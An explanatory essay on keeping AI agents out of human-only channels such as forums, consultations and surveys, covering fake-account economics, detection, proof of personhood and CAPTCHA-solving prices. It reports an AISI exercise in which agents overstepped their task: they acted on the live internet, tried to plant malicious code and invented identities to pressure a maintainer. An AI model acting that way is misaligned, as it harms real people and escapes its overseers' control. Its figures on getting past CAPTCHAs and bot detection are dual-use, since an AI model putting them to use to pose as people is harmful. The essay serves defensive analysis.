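# Keeping AI agents out of human-only channels: raising costs, detecting agents and proving personhood

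## What is a human-only channel, and how can agents be kept out?

A human-only channel is an online place or service whose owner wants only people to take part, such as a discussion forum, petition, survey or inbox. Some owners have written this rule down, but many never did because only people were likely to take part when the channel opened. That has changed with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on the internet by themselves, either on someone's behalf or their own. An agent can read a page, fill in a form, post a comment and register for an account. It usually has an operator, the person or organisation that runs one or more agents or fake accounts.

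Owners who want to reserve a channel for people can require more money or effort to enter, try to recognise agents by their behaviour, or ask for proof that a person stands behind each account. How well these methods work depends on what the owner wants to protect, which varies a good deal between channels.

The moderators of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, forbid generated and AI-edited comments because "HN is for conversation between humans". A moderator who posts as dang had said earlier that the site never allowed bots or generated comments, even long before ChatGPT, except from one account. But dang was reluctant to add the rule to the written guidelines, partly because the area was still fuzzy and changing fast.

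In a public consultation, a government agency publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. Officials read the comments for their arguments and for some sense of how many people hold each view. The Georgetown researcher Renée DiResta writes in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that such systems were "designed to hear from citizens, not to authenticate them". In a paid survey, a company or research group pays each respondent a small sum and treats every completed questionnaire as one person's answers. The payment gives anyone who can easily produce answers a reason to submit many questionnaires.

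### Exclusion and a fair count

A channel owner who wants "no bots" may want exclusion, meaning that no agent takes part, however honest it is, or a fair count, meaning that no party counts as more than one person. People confuse these aims because a flood of automated comments defeats both, but a channel can achieve one without the other. If a woman dictates her opinion of a new bus route to an AI assistant, which tidies the wording and files a single comment in her name, the count is still right even though an agent took part. A lobbyist who types forty letters by hand and signs them with forty names is counted as forty people, even though no agent was involved.

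The lobbyist's trick is a Sybil attack, in which one party acts through many identities that appear to be different people. *When AI Bots Look Human* (Siquiera, 2026) defines the attack by how easily a single actor can appear as many, and distinguishes it from bot activity. Agents make such attacks much easier. DiResta calls it "Sybil collapse" when one human can field a thousand convincing agents and every system that depends on counting individuals begins to fail. She separates this from "attribution collapse", where nobody can tell whether an agent is acting as a person, on behalf of a person or instead of one, and so nobody knows whom to hold responsible.

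Hacker News mostly needs to keep agents out, because even one agent posing as a member spoils the conversation. A consultation mostly needs to count responses fairly. A survey needs to do both, because even one answer made up by software is no evidence of what people think.

Some engineers think exclusion is the wrong goal. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web, writes in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". It argues that site owners care about intent and behaviour, meaning whether a visitor is attacking the site, overloading it or gaming its advertisements. That seems right for a shop or a news site, but it is much less convincing for a forum or a survey, whose purpose depends on the participants being human.

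### What the traffic figures count

The most quoted number in this area is the share of web traffic that is automated, which isn't relevant to either aim. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (30 September 2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is now automated. The company's public tracker, Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, shows the share of HTTP requests for HTML pages that come from bots, where a request is one browser or program asking for one page. That share was 57.5% in June 2026, according to Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026). There is no standard measure, because no company sees the whole web. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure of 53%, up from 51% in 2024.

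This figure measures requests, so it doesn't mean that half the people online are fake. A program that copies a million pages makes a million requests and may never open an account, while someone posing as fifty citizens might need only a few hundred requests to file fifty comments. Much of the automated traffic comes from scrapers and search indexers, as specialists point out in IBM's *The web's top user?*, and a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that AI training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026 from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify. Agents that carry out tasks in a browser, and so could plausibly sign a petition, made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarises data from the security firm HUMAN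 Security. But Osmonbekov, citing the same firm, reports that traffic from these agents rose 7,851% in a year.

Agents can also be miscounted as humans. Osmonbekov notes that agents imitating human browsing routinely get past traditional filters, so the most convincing ones are probably counted as people. Meta's estimate for Facebook at least uses the right unit, accounts. Siquiera reports that in the last quarter of 2024 the company acted against 1.4 billion fake accounts and estimated that fakes made up around 3% of monthly active users. An owner can learn little from these figures about how many of the fakes were agents.

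### Three kinds of entrant

The mildest case of an agent entering a human-only channel is an assistant acting for one user. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them. In a conversation, the difference can be obvious. DiResta describes a group chat in which one member had given an agent access to his WhatsApp account. The agent replied in a thread on his behalf, in a style noticeably different from his, and admitted to being a bot when someone asked. The moderator removed it and declared the chat humans-only. The agent had not lied or added a participant to the group; it had only spoken in its owner's place. Each channel has to decide whether to allow this kind of delegation, in which a person lets an agent act under that person's account or credential.

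In a fleet, one operator runs many agents or accounts and wants them to pass for independent people. DiResta's example is STOIC, an Israeli company that posted AI-generated comments through accounts posing as Canadian locals, students and African Americans, until Meta took action against it. A fleet operator has a purpose and usually a budget, and can work out what one more account costs and what it brings in. That makes fleets dangerous, but it also means a channel's owner can try to deter them by making each account cost more or bring in less.

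An agent may also open accounts without being asked, though until recently this was mostly hypothetical. The clearest real case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026), posted on 4 August, describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

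No one had told the agent to invent people or forbidden it from doing so. The test conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But in some runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the rate of 10 in 122 should not be applied to ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

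Still, AISI, the operator, learned what its agents were doing from an alarm about unusual data transfers, about three days after the behaviour began. Rules addressed to operators don't help much when operators don't know what their agents are doing. They may not help much anyway. A 2018 California law requires bot operators to disclose their bots, but DiResta found no reported case of enforcement. The number of accounts was also a poor guide to the number of agents, because one agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and followed them.

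### Three families of defence

Economic friction requires each entrant to give up money, effort, computation or something scarce. The channel's owner might charge a fee, take a deposit that is returned unless the entrant breaks the rules, or require a phone number, which is harder to get than an email address. Meeting the requirement shows that an entrant is willing to do so, but not who or what the entrant is. A person who wants one account meets it once, while an operator who wants a thousand must meet it a thousand times, and if it is expensive enough, the fake accounts lose money. Friction can therefore protect a fair count. It does little to exclude agents, because an assistant with one user meets the requirement only once, just as the user would. The effect on an agent like the one in AISI's exercise is harder to say, because that agent was trying to finish a task rather than profit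 from each account.

Behavioural detection means judging whether a visitor is an agent from its actions, browser, network and account history. It is the only one of the three families aimed directly at excluding agents. It measures how closely a visitor's behaviour resembles the way people usually handle a keyboard, a screen and a browser. *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a July 2026 proposal for an internet standard, lists some of the cruder signs of an agent: a high volume of requests, very short gaps between them, and an apparent attempt to fetch the entire site. Subtler systems analyse cursor paths, scrolling and typing rhythm. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reports that Cloudflare's newest tool, Precursor, follows a visitor's whole session rather than relying on a single check at the start.

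A persistent weakness of detection is the false positive, in which a person is wrongly judged to be an agent. Detection systems commonly reduce their evidence to a score. According to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), Google's reCAPTCHA v3 produces a score between 0 and 1, with values near 1 indicating a probable person, and most sites use 0.5 as the cut-off. Raising the cut-off turns away more agents but also more people. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study that found detection systems wrongly flagging real traffic, with "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%. If 10,000 people tried to join a consultation with a 7% false-positive rate, 700 of them would face an obstacle. Those 700 would be very unlikely to be a random sample. Cloudflare mentions people who use screen readers and employees whose companies route their traffic through a proxy as visitors who no longer fit the usual pattern.

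The CAPTCHA, the best-known check, falls somewhere between friction and detection. It is a test that should be easy for people and hard for software, and its name abbreviates "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The search engine AltaVista added a distorted-text test to its submission form in 1997, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name in 2000. Rijo argues that the premise was economic from the start. The task was supposed to be cheap for a person and expensive for a program, so that anyone registering accounts at machine speed would run up a large bill. On that view, a CAPTCHA that programs can solve still works as long as solving it costs more than the account is worth.

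Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account on the same service. It relies on the scarcity of people, since an operator can use software to generate a thousand profiles in an afternoon but would find it harder to recruit a thousand people willing to enrol. Several schemes exist, including the personhood credentials that DiResta and co-authors proposed in 2024, which reveal only that someone is a distinct person. The proof is only as reliable as the enrolment process. It also doesn't exclude agents, because a verified person can still automate the account or lend it to someone else. Siquiera concedes this, and the concession deserves some weight because Siquiera is writing for Parity, a company that develops the technology.

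An assistant that serves one user can pay a single fee with that user's money and show that user's genuine credential, so neither friction nor proof of personhood gives a channel's owner grounds to turn it away. Only detection might catch it, and there may be very little to detect if the assistant works slowly, in the user's own browser and under the user's own account.

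## When does a cost stop agents but not people?

Raising costs can't keep that assistant out, but it can make the thousandth fake account unprofitable. Whether it does depends on four quantities. Opening an account costs the operator c. Each action on the account, such as posting a comment, earns the operator v and costs r, mostly for computing. After each action, the channel's owner removes the account with probability d.

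### The break-even price

Every account gets its first action. It gets a second with probability 1 − d, a third with probability (1 − d)², and so on, which adds up to an average of 1/d actions. Since each action brings in v − r, the account earns (v − r)/d over its life, and fake accounts lose money when

c > (v − r)/d

The right-hand side is the break-even price. To take invented round numbers, let each action earn 1 cent and cost 0.1 cent to run.

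| Chance of removal per action | Average actions per account | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $9.00 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 cents |
| 10% | 10 | 9 cents |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 cents |

An operator who pays 30 cents per account makes a profit of 60 cents on each at a removal rate of 1%, but loses 21 cents on each at a rate of 10%.

Cost and detection multiply each other's effect. Rearranging the condition gives c × d > v − r, where c × d is the average amount the operator spends on accounts per action. A $3 account with a 1% removal rate and a 30-cent account with a 10% removal rate both come to 3 cents an action, so the operator loses the same 2.1 cents per action. An owner can therefore make up for poor detection with a higher price, or for a low price with better detection. But if accounts are free, the operator can open another after each removal and still make money, as long as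 the action takes effect before the removal.

Better detection lowers the break-even price most where detection is poor. Raising the removal rate from 1% to 2% lowers the price by 45 cents, while raising it from 10% to 11% lowers it by less than a cent. The formula depends only on the average number of actions, so it still holds if the owner checks new accounts more closely than old ones. It assumes that the last action pays. If the owner deletes the final comment before anyone reads it, the break-even price at 10% removal drops from 9 cents to 8.

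AI has changed this calculation mainly through r. Suppose an operator used to pay people 0.8 cents for each comment. At 1% removal, the break-even price was 20 cents, so a 50-cent account made fakes unprofitable. If agents write each comment for 0.1 cent, the break-even price rises to 90 cents and the same account makes a profit of 40 cents.

Many institutions never needed to add a barrier to entry because writing took enough effort to limit submissions. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) recounts that the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because AI had generated so many of them. As far as the editors could tell, many submitters had pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI and sent in the result, which took almost no effort.

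### What a person will put up with

A person will open an account if it costs less than the account is worth to them over the whole time they expect to use it. To stop agents but not people, the cost must therefore be higher than the price at which someone running agents breaks even on an account, and lower than what one account is worth to an honest user.

Sometimes no cost will stop agents without also stopping people. If the members of a hobby forum each value their account at $20, any cost between 90 cents and $20 would deter fakes at a 1% removal rate without driving members away. But readers who want to comment on a news story might accept a cost of only five cents. To bring the break-even price down to 4.5 cents, the site would have to remove fakes after about one action in five, and a detector that aggressive would probably remove many real readers too.

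A petition usually allows one signature per account, so an operator can't spread the cost of opening an account over a hundred actions. The break-even price is then v − r, or 0.9 cents with the invented numbers. But a signature may be worth far more than a cent to someone who badly wants the petition to succeed.

The same check may also burden a person and an operator differently. A two-minute form takes two minutes of a person's time, but the operator uses only the computing time of the agent that fills it in. A check has to cost the operator more than the break-even price while staying tolerable for people, so one that burdens people more than agents is a poor choice even if it looks strict.

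Charging a cost doesn't distinguish people from agents, so it lets in both the one-user assistant and an operator with a lucrative use for a few accounts. If each action earns a dollar instead of a cent, the break-even price at 1% removal is $99.90, which is more than most people would pay to join a forum. A fee therefore limits how many low-value accounts an operator can afford, but it doesn't keep out high-value ones.

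### Dues, fees and one identifier per person

Economists were studying easily replaced accounts before AI agents could open them. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how people can keep cooperating online when anyone can abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one. One of their examples is a woman who claimed to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in a support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another.

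In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. After every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the last round, and nearly everyone cooperates. But a cheat who can get a new name for free can come back as a newcomer with a clean record.

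One remedy is to impose dues on newcomers. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own. Anyone who cheats and starts again under a new name has to go through this again, and loses enough to make cheating pointless. Friedman and Resnick saw versions of this already in use: eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and in online trades of Magic cards the person without a reputation had to send their card first.

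Dues are wasteful because most newcomers have done nothing wrong. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff falls from 1 point to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large population where players can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes, so letting people change names means accepting some distrust of newcomers. The same holds if a few players are malicious.

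The break-even calculation also applies to dues. Suppose a forum gives no visibility to an account's first 50 posts, so they earn the operator nothing. If 1% of fake accounts are removed after each post, about 60% survive to the 51st, and the break-even price falls from 90 cents to about 50. If 10% are removed after each post, only one in 200 survives, and fake accounts lose money even when they cost nothing to open. So dues, like fees, work much better with good detection. Honest newcomers also have to write 50 posts that hardly anyone reads, which committed members may accept but casual visitors won't.

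An entry fee is a more direct way to make a new name expensive. Friedman and Resnick write a player's payoff as V/α − λF, where V is the payoff per round, α the share of players who leave each round, F the fee and λ how much money matters to that player. Like the break-even sum, this multiplies income per round by the length of the stay, then subtracts the cost of getting in. However, α is the chance that a player loses interest and leaves, whereas d in the break-even sum is the chance of removal.

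A fee deters some players less than others because money matters less to them. In Friedman and Resnick's example, the chance of leaving after each round, α, is 0.1, so a stay lasts ten rounds on average and is worth 10 points if everyone cooperates. The weight a player gives to money, λ, is 1 for poor players, who won't pay more than 10. For wealthy players λ is 0.01, so a fee of 10 takes away only a tenth of a point, while cheating once gains them a whole point. The fee would have to exceed 100 to deter them, and that would keep out every poor player. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best fee will often exclude some players and still fail to deter the wealthiest. An operator with a campaign budget is in much the same position as those wealthy players. A deposit would be easier on honest members, but some authority would have to decide who forfeits it.

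Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one identifier that they can't replace for each "arena", which might be a single forum or a group of forums. An intermediary issues the identifiers. They explain the cryptography by analogy with an envelope. A player writes her chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't asked before and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. She takes the letter out and shows it as proof, and the intermediary never learns which pseudonym is hers. In the model, these identifiers restore almost complete cooperation without shutting out the poor.

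The scheme makes the first account nearly free and the second very expensive, because a second account requires another person's identity. A flat fee can't do this because it is the same for both accounts. Friedman and Resnick recognized that someone could collect several identifiers by using other people's identities, but they expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. They had in mind people who wanted to protect their reputations, and had no reason to consider how much a stranger might pay to use someone else's identity.

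### Burdens that fall on the wrong party

A channel can also require effort instead of money. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, analysed this for welfare programmes, where a government wants to help people in need but can't observe who they are. They call a pure burden that applicants must bear to qualify an "ordeal". If a payment is worth 100 units to one applicant and 10 to another, an ordeal with a burden of 11 units leaves the first applicant 89 units ahead and the second 1 unit behind, so only the first applies.

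That ordeal burdens both applicants equally and works because they gain different amounts. Ordeals can also work by burdening the impostor more. A requirement to do menial work for low wages may be a much larger burden for someone with a concealed job to go to than for someone with few alternatives. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions must "impose substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients". They add that any feasible set of restrictions will still miss some impostors and turn away some of the people it was meant to help.

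In a human-only channel, the impostor is an agent or its operator, and many familiar burdens are now lighter for the impostor. Eyal and Herlitz, who write about ordeals in health care, give waiting, travel and form-filling as examples. Agents fill in forms quickly and cheaply, and they can wait in a thousand queues at once without losing an afternoon as a person would. Only travel still clearly falls harder on the operator, who would have to send somebody to a counter for every account. But travel is also a heavy burden on many honest people, and hardly anyone would do it to join a forum.

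Written effort is the best-studied burden of this kind, though the evidence comes from hiring and is about workers' ability, not whether they are human. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a bid. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted who would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

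Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals reveal nothing about workers' ability. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are probably an upper bound on what had happened by then, because the simulation assumes a complete loss of the signal. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that an AI cover-letter tool on the same platform helped the weakest writers most, supplying the skill that writing a letter had previously tested.

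Making the task harder may only add to the burden on people. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* reports a field experiment with a cash-transfer programme in Indonesia. Requiring people to apply led them to select themselves, but making the application slightly harder added to their burden without necessarily improving the selection. The paper estimated that waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before the researchers could detect any further effect. *Screening Frontiers (2026)*, a theoretical paper on combining ordeals with taxes, argues that an ordeal is worth adding only if it sorts people in the right direction and makes the tax better at telling them apart. An essay question on a sign-up page fails the first condition if agents find it easier than people do.

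Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, work out what an employer should do instead. Their employer can see each applicant's record but must infer other qualities from materials such as cover letters, which some applicants can fake with far less effort than others. As these differences in faking ability grow, the best policy approaches hiring on the record alone. Requiring letters anyway wastes applicants' effort. The letters keep a little value, and the employer makes the best use of it by hiring applicants with strong records directly and letting some of the others qualify through a letter.

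A forum could copy this by admitting accounts with a long history elsewhere and setting a task only for the rest. But Qian and Yu assume that, among applicants with similar records, talent for faking is unrelated to real quality. This assumption overstates how well the task would work when the agents the forum wants to keep out are the best at faking.

### How enforcement can produce more fakes

The break-even formula treats each fake account as a separate investment, but many buyers care about a total, such as a follower count. In October 2019, a microblogger with 3.8 million followers on the Chinese platform Weibo posted an advertisement that drew 121,000 views within 50 minutes but no sales, because so many of the followers were fake. *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts* (Huang and Liu, *Management Science*, 2025) opens with this case and models the market behind it.

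In the model, an influencer is either good or mediocre. Some users can tell which, and the rest judge by the number of followers. The platform chooses how hard to fight fake accounts. More effort raises the price of a fake account, but it also annoys real users, who face more checks and more mistaken accusations.

When the platform makes little effort to stop fake followers, a mediocre influencer buys just enough of them to match the good influencer's follower count. In this range, a higher base price doesn't change how many fakes the influencer buys, because the gap to fill stays the same. More effort by the platform can even increase the number of fakes. The extra bother makes some well-informed users stop following, and the mediocre influencer loses more of them than the good one does, so the gap widens. In the model, the number of fakes is proportional to the time and bother it takes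 a real person to follow the influencer, so doubling both doubles the number of fakes, as long as imitation is still worthwhile.

If the platform puts in more effort, fakes become too expensive for this kind of imitation. The good influencer then starts buying them to reach a total that the mediocre one can't afford to match, and the number of fakes can jump. Effort must be higher still for neither influencer to buy any. A weak crackdown may therefore leave a platform with more fake accounts than no crackdown.

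Huang and Liu also find that a platform interested only in profit will make no effort to stop fakes, because confusion about quality brings in more real followers and more advertising revenue. A platform that also considers its users' welfare may make some effort, but tends to do less than users would want. Both the platform and its users can gain from checks that raise the price of a fake with less bother for real people.

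This model is theoretical and has no data on how many fake accounts anyone bought. It covers only accounts that inflate an influencer's popularity. I don't expect its predictions to hold in a paid survey, where each fake respondent earns its own fee and the break-even formula fits better.

### Operators who don't need a profit

The basic model also assumes that every action earns the same, but an account with a good reputation can earn the most by abusing it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) extends Friedman and Resnick's problem to AI agents that sell services. In its model, a better reputation attracts more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. The agent compares the income from staying honest with the gain from cheating once and starting again under a new identity. If starting again is cheap and a new reputation grows quickly, reputation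 alone won't keep the agent honest. Requiring a stake that the agent forfeits for misconduct helps, but also makes honest work more expensive. For a channel's owner, a low removal rate among old accounts is therefore weak evidence that those accounts are safe.

The model fails more seriously when the operator isn't trying to make money. Huang and Liu leave out political fake accounts, and Friedman and Resnick allow for malicious players who enjoy causing discord. Schneier on Security gives the example of lobbyists who use AI to write many letters and pass them off as individual opinions. The letters earn nothing individually, but together they could change a vote or regulation, which might be worth millions to a client. The formula therefore has no useful v, and there is no break-even price to exceed.

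A cost still limits what such an operator can do, because its budget is finite. The cost per action is c × d + r, whatever the motive. With accounts at 90 cents, a removal rate of 1% and running costs of 0.1 cent, an action costs 1 cent and $10,000 pays for a million comments. At a 10% removal rate, it pays for about 110,000. If a consultation accepts only one comment per account, the same money buys about 11,000 comments, and raising the price of an account to $9 cuts that to about 1,100. Those could still outnumber the genuine comments in a consultation that normally attracts a few hundred people, and $9 is far more than most citizens would pay to comment on a bus route.

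An agent that opens accounts to finish a task is even harder to price out, because it may need only a few. The agent in AISI's exercise invented several identities to pressure a single maintainer. At 90 cents each, they would have cost a few dollars.

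## What does the market for solved CAPTCHAs show?

The 90-cent accounts in the last section were an invented example, but solved CAPTCHAs have had a real price since at least 2006. A solved CAPTCHA shows only that someone produced the right answer. If an operator pays a stranger a small fee to read the distorted letters, a human has passed the test, but that human isn't the visitor.

The price of a solved CAPTCHA started at about one cent. In September 2006 the security company Symantec described an advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver that drew bids of roughly $10 per thousand. Solving services soon followed. These businesses solve CAPTCHAs for a fee, using workers, software or both.

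### Both sides of the counter

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this market by joining it as customers and as workers. As customers, they sent each of eight paid services one CAPTCHA every five minutes for up to about four months. Seven of the eight gave the right answer 86% to 89% of the time, and the median wait was 14 seconds. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The $20 service was no more accurate than one that charged $2, but it was faster and its workers learned unfamiliar puzzles more quickly.

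The researchers also signed up as workers on two of the job sites that supplied these services. They didn't want to help anyone get into a protected website, so they solved nothing themselves. They posed as paying customers and sent each task back to the same service, where other workers solved it. Over 82 days they recorded almost 54,000 CAPTCHAs that customers wanted solved.

Workers earned between 50 cents and $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, down from as much as $10 in 2007. Recruiters had moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam to find cheaper labour. At 12 seconds per CAPTCHA, a worker paid $1 per thousand earns 30 cents an hour. One job site published the earnings of its top 100 workers, who averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009 and $47 a month later, after the site cut its bonuses. The owner of another service told the researchers that half of its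 revenue was profit, so retail prices had room to fall further.

Software was a minor competitor to human workers at the time, and the service owner, who had tried it, called it "a big waste of time". Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of the CAPTCHAs it tries. The same $10,000 buys 20 million correct answers from workers at 50 cents per thousand, so the program has to make more than 65 million attempts before it is cheaper. It was unlikely to last that long, because a site could quickly switch to a new kind of CAPTCHA, and the programmer would then have to solve another difficult computer vision problem.

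Workers adapted much more easily. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a test in which visitors had to tell cats from dogs in pictures. Within six weeks one service offered to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. Its answers took about 2.3 times as long as usual, so the price rose roughly in proportion to the labour.

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that an owner should judge a CAPTCHA by the cost it adds to an abuser's business. They used an estimate that a spam message for pharmaceuticals earned about a thousandth of a cent. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved, getting past the CAPTCHA on a new email account cost a tenth of a cent, so the account had to send about 100 messages to pay for itself. By the break-even formula, the spammer would lose money if the provider removed accounts at a rate above 1% per message. The researchers warned that the revenue figure came from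 a single study. They advised relying on the CAPTCHA up to the break-even point and adding more burdensome checks only beyond it.

### Prices in 2026

Solving CAPTCHAs is now cheaper, though most prices haven't collapsed. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) found one service advertising wages of 26 cents per thousand text CAPTCHAs and $1 per thousand image CAPTCHAs. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that retail prices are stable at $1 to $4 per thousand.

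*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of what buyers get from CAPTCHA-solving services. It covered seven services, which charged between 10 cents and $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The researchers built their own login pages, protected each with a different CAPTCHA, and ran 100 trials for every combination of service and CAPTCHA that the service claimed to support. They checked every result with the company that provided the CAPTCHA rather than relying on the services' own reports.

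| Test | Services offering it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2, checkbox or invisible | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile, which usually shows no puzzle | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy pictures | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the whole session | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

The time each service took hints at who or what solved the CAPTCHAs. Some returned a reCAPTCHA v2 result in 7 to 14 seconds, and the speed of the fastest suggests software. Others took 50 seconds or more, which would fit a person or a real browser. Customers see the same interface either way and don't need to know which method the service uses.

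CAPTCHA-solving services did badly on reCAPTCHA v3 because it scores the visitor's session and has no puzzle whose answer could be bought. Work done elsewhere by a stranger reflects little of that session's history. Three of the seven services never reached the usual passing score of 0.5. This matters because v3 is the most common of the four tests. Ousat and colleagues found at least one of the four on 35,786 popular websites, and v3 on 67% of those.

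Still, 23% is a weaker barrier than it looks. The most successful service passed 63% of the time and charged at most $3 per thousand. Even if customers paid for every failure, a pass would cost them less than half a cent. Failures hurt an operator only if the site responds to them, for example by blocking an address after several bad attempts, as many forums already did in 2010. An operator also doesn't have to use a service, since some agents that ran their own browsers did far better on the same test.

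At these prices, a CAPTCHA at registration does very little to deter the last section's invented operator, who makes a profit of 0.9 cents per comment. Even at $5 per thousand, the top of the range, a solved CAPTCHA costs half a cent, which the first comment covers. The price matters more to the spammer who makes a thousandth of a cent per message. But if the cheapest service is good enough, that spammer now needs only about 10 messages to recover the cost of the CAPTCHA, compared with 100 in 2010. The email provider therefore has to catch the account ten times as fast to have the same effect.

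### What an AI model pays per puzzle

General AI models that can read images can also be used to solve CAPTCHAs, though for a while this was expensive. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. The models did well when they only had to recognise something, such as which pictures contained a certain animal, but badly when they had to count objects in a cluttered scene or click on an exact spot. GPT-5 could describe the right place and then click hundreds of pixels away from it.

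A model that fails can try again, so its average cost per pass is the cost of one attempt divided by its success rate. If an attempt costs 2 cents, a pass costs 4 cents at a 50% success rate and 20 cents at a 10% success rate. Wang and colleagues put GPT-5's cost at under 10 cents per pass on the easier CAPTCHA types and 10 to 100 times as much on the six hardest.

They describe the cost on easy puzzles as human-like, but they put the price of human services at 0.5 to 2 cents per CAPTCHA, or $5 to $20 per thousand. The highest price Ousat and colleagues found was $5 per thousand, the bottom of that range. At ten cents per pass, GPT-5 would cost $100 per thousand, 20 times as much, so anyone who wanted solved CAPTCHAs in bulk in 2025 had little reason to use it.

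Wang and colleagues then redesigned an easy puzzle to exploit these weaknesses. Visitors had to click on each of an animal's visible eyes instead of choosing the pictures that contained the animal. Success rates fell from above 90% to zero for the GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to between 20% and 23% for two other models.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents 27 new families of puzzles designed to stop AI agents. Some show shapes that are visible only while they move. In others, the visitor must drag pieces into place or keep track of an object as it passes behind another. A program can generate endless new examples of nearly all of them. The best-performing model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9% of the puzzles, while people with a computing background solved 98.8%, in 31 seconds on average.

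Costs varied even more than scores. GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run on 135 puzzles and solved about eight, or roughly $390 per solved puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 to run on 519 puzzles and solved about 17, or roughly 40 cents per solved puzzle. An operator would choose the cheaper model, so $390 is a poor measure of the protection these puzzles give.

The 5.9% figure has other limitations. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to select the puzzles, keeping only families on which it scored below 30%, so its low score partly reflects that selection. Giving the model a written hint for each family only doubled its overall score, to 6.4%, but raised its score on one family from 15% to 100%. A site that relied on that family alone would have lost its protection. The models tested also date from late 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

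The puzzles were also harder for people than the headline result suggests. Eight participants without a computing background solved 85.2% of them, and the oldest, who was over 80, solved two thirds. Eight people are too few for a reliable rate, but if this rate held more widely, about one honest visitor in seven would fail at the first attempt.

### Solvers that keep up

Motoyama and colleagues' case against software solvers depended on sites being able to change their puzzles before a programmer could earn back the cost of a new solver. That assumption is now much less safe. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reported software that solved this popular test about as accurately as five human services, more than 3.5 times faster than the quickest of them, and at almost no running cost. But the software could recognise only the kinds of object in its training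 data, so a site could still defeat it by asking about other kinds.

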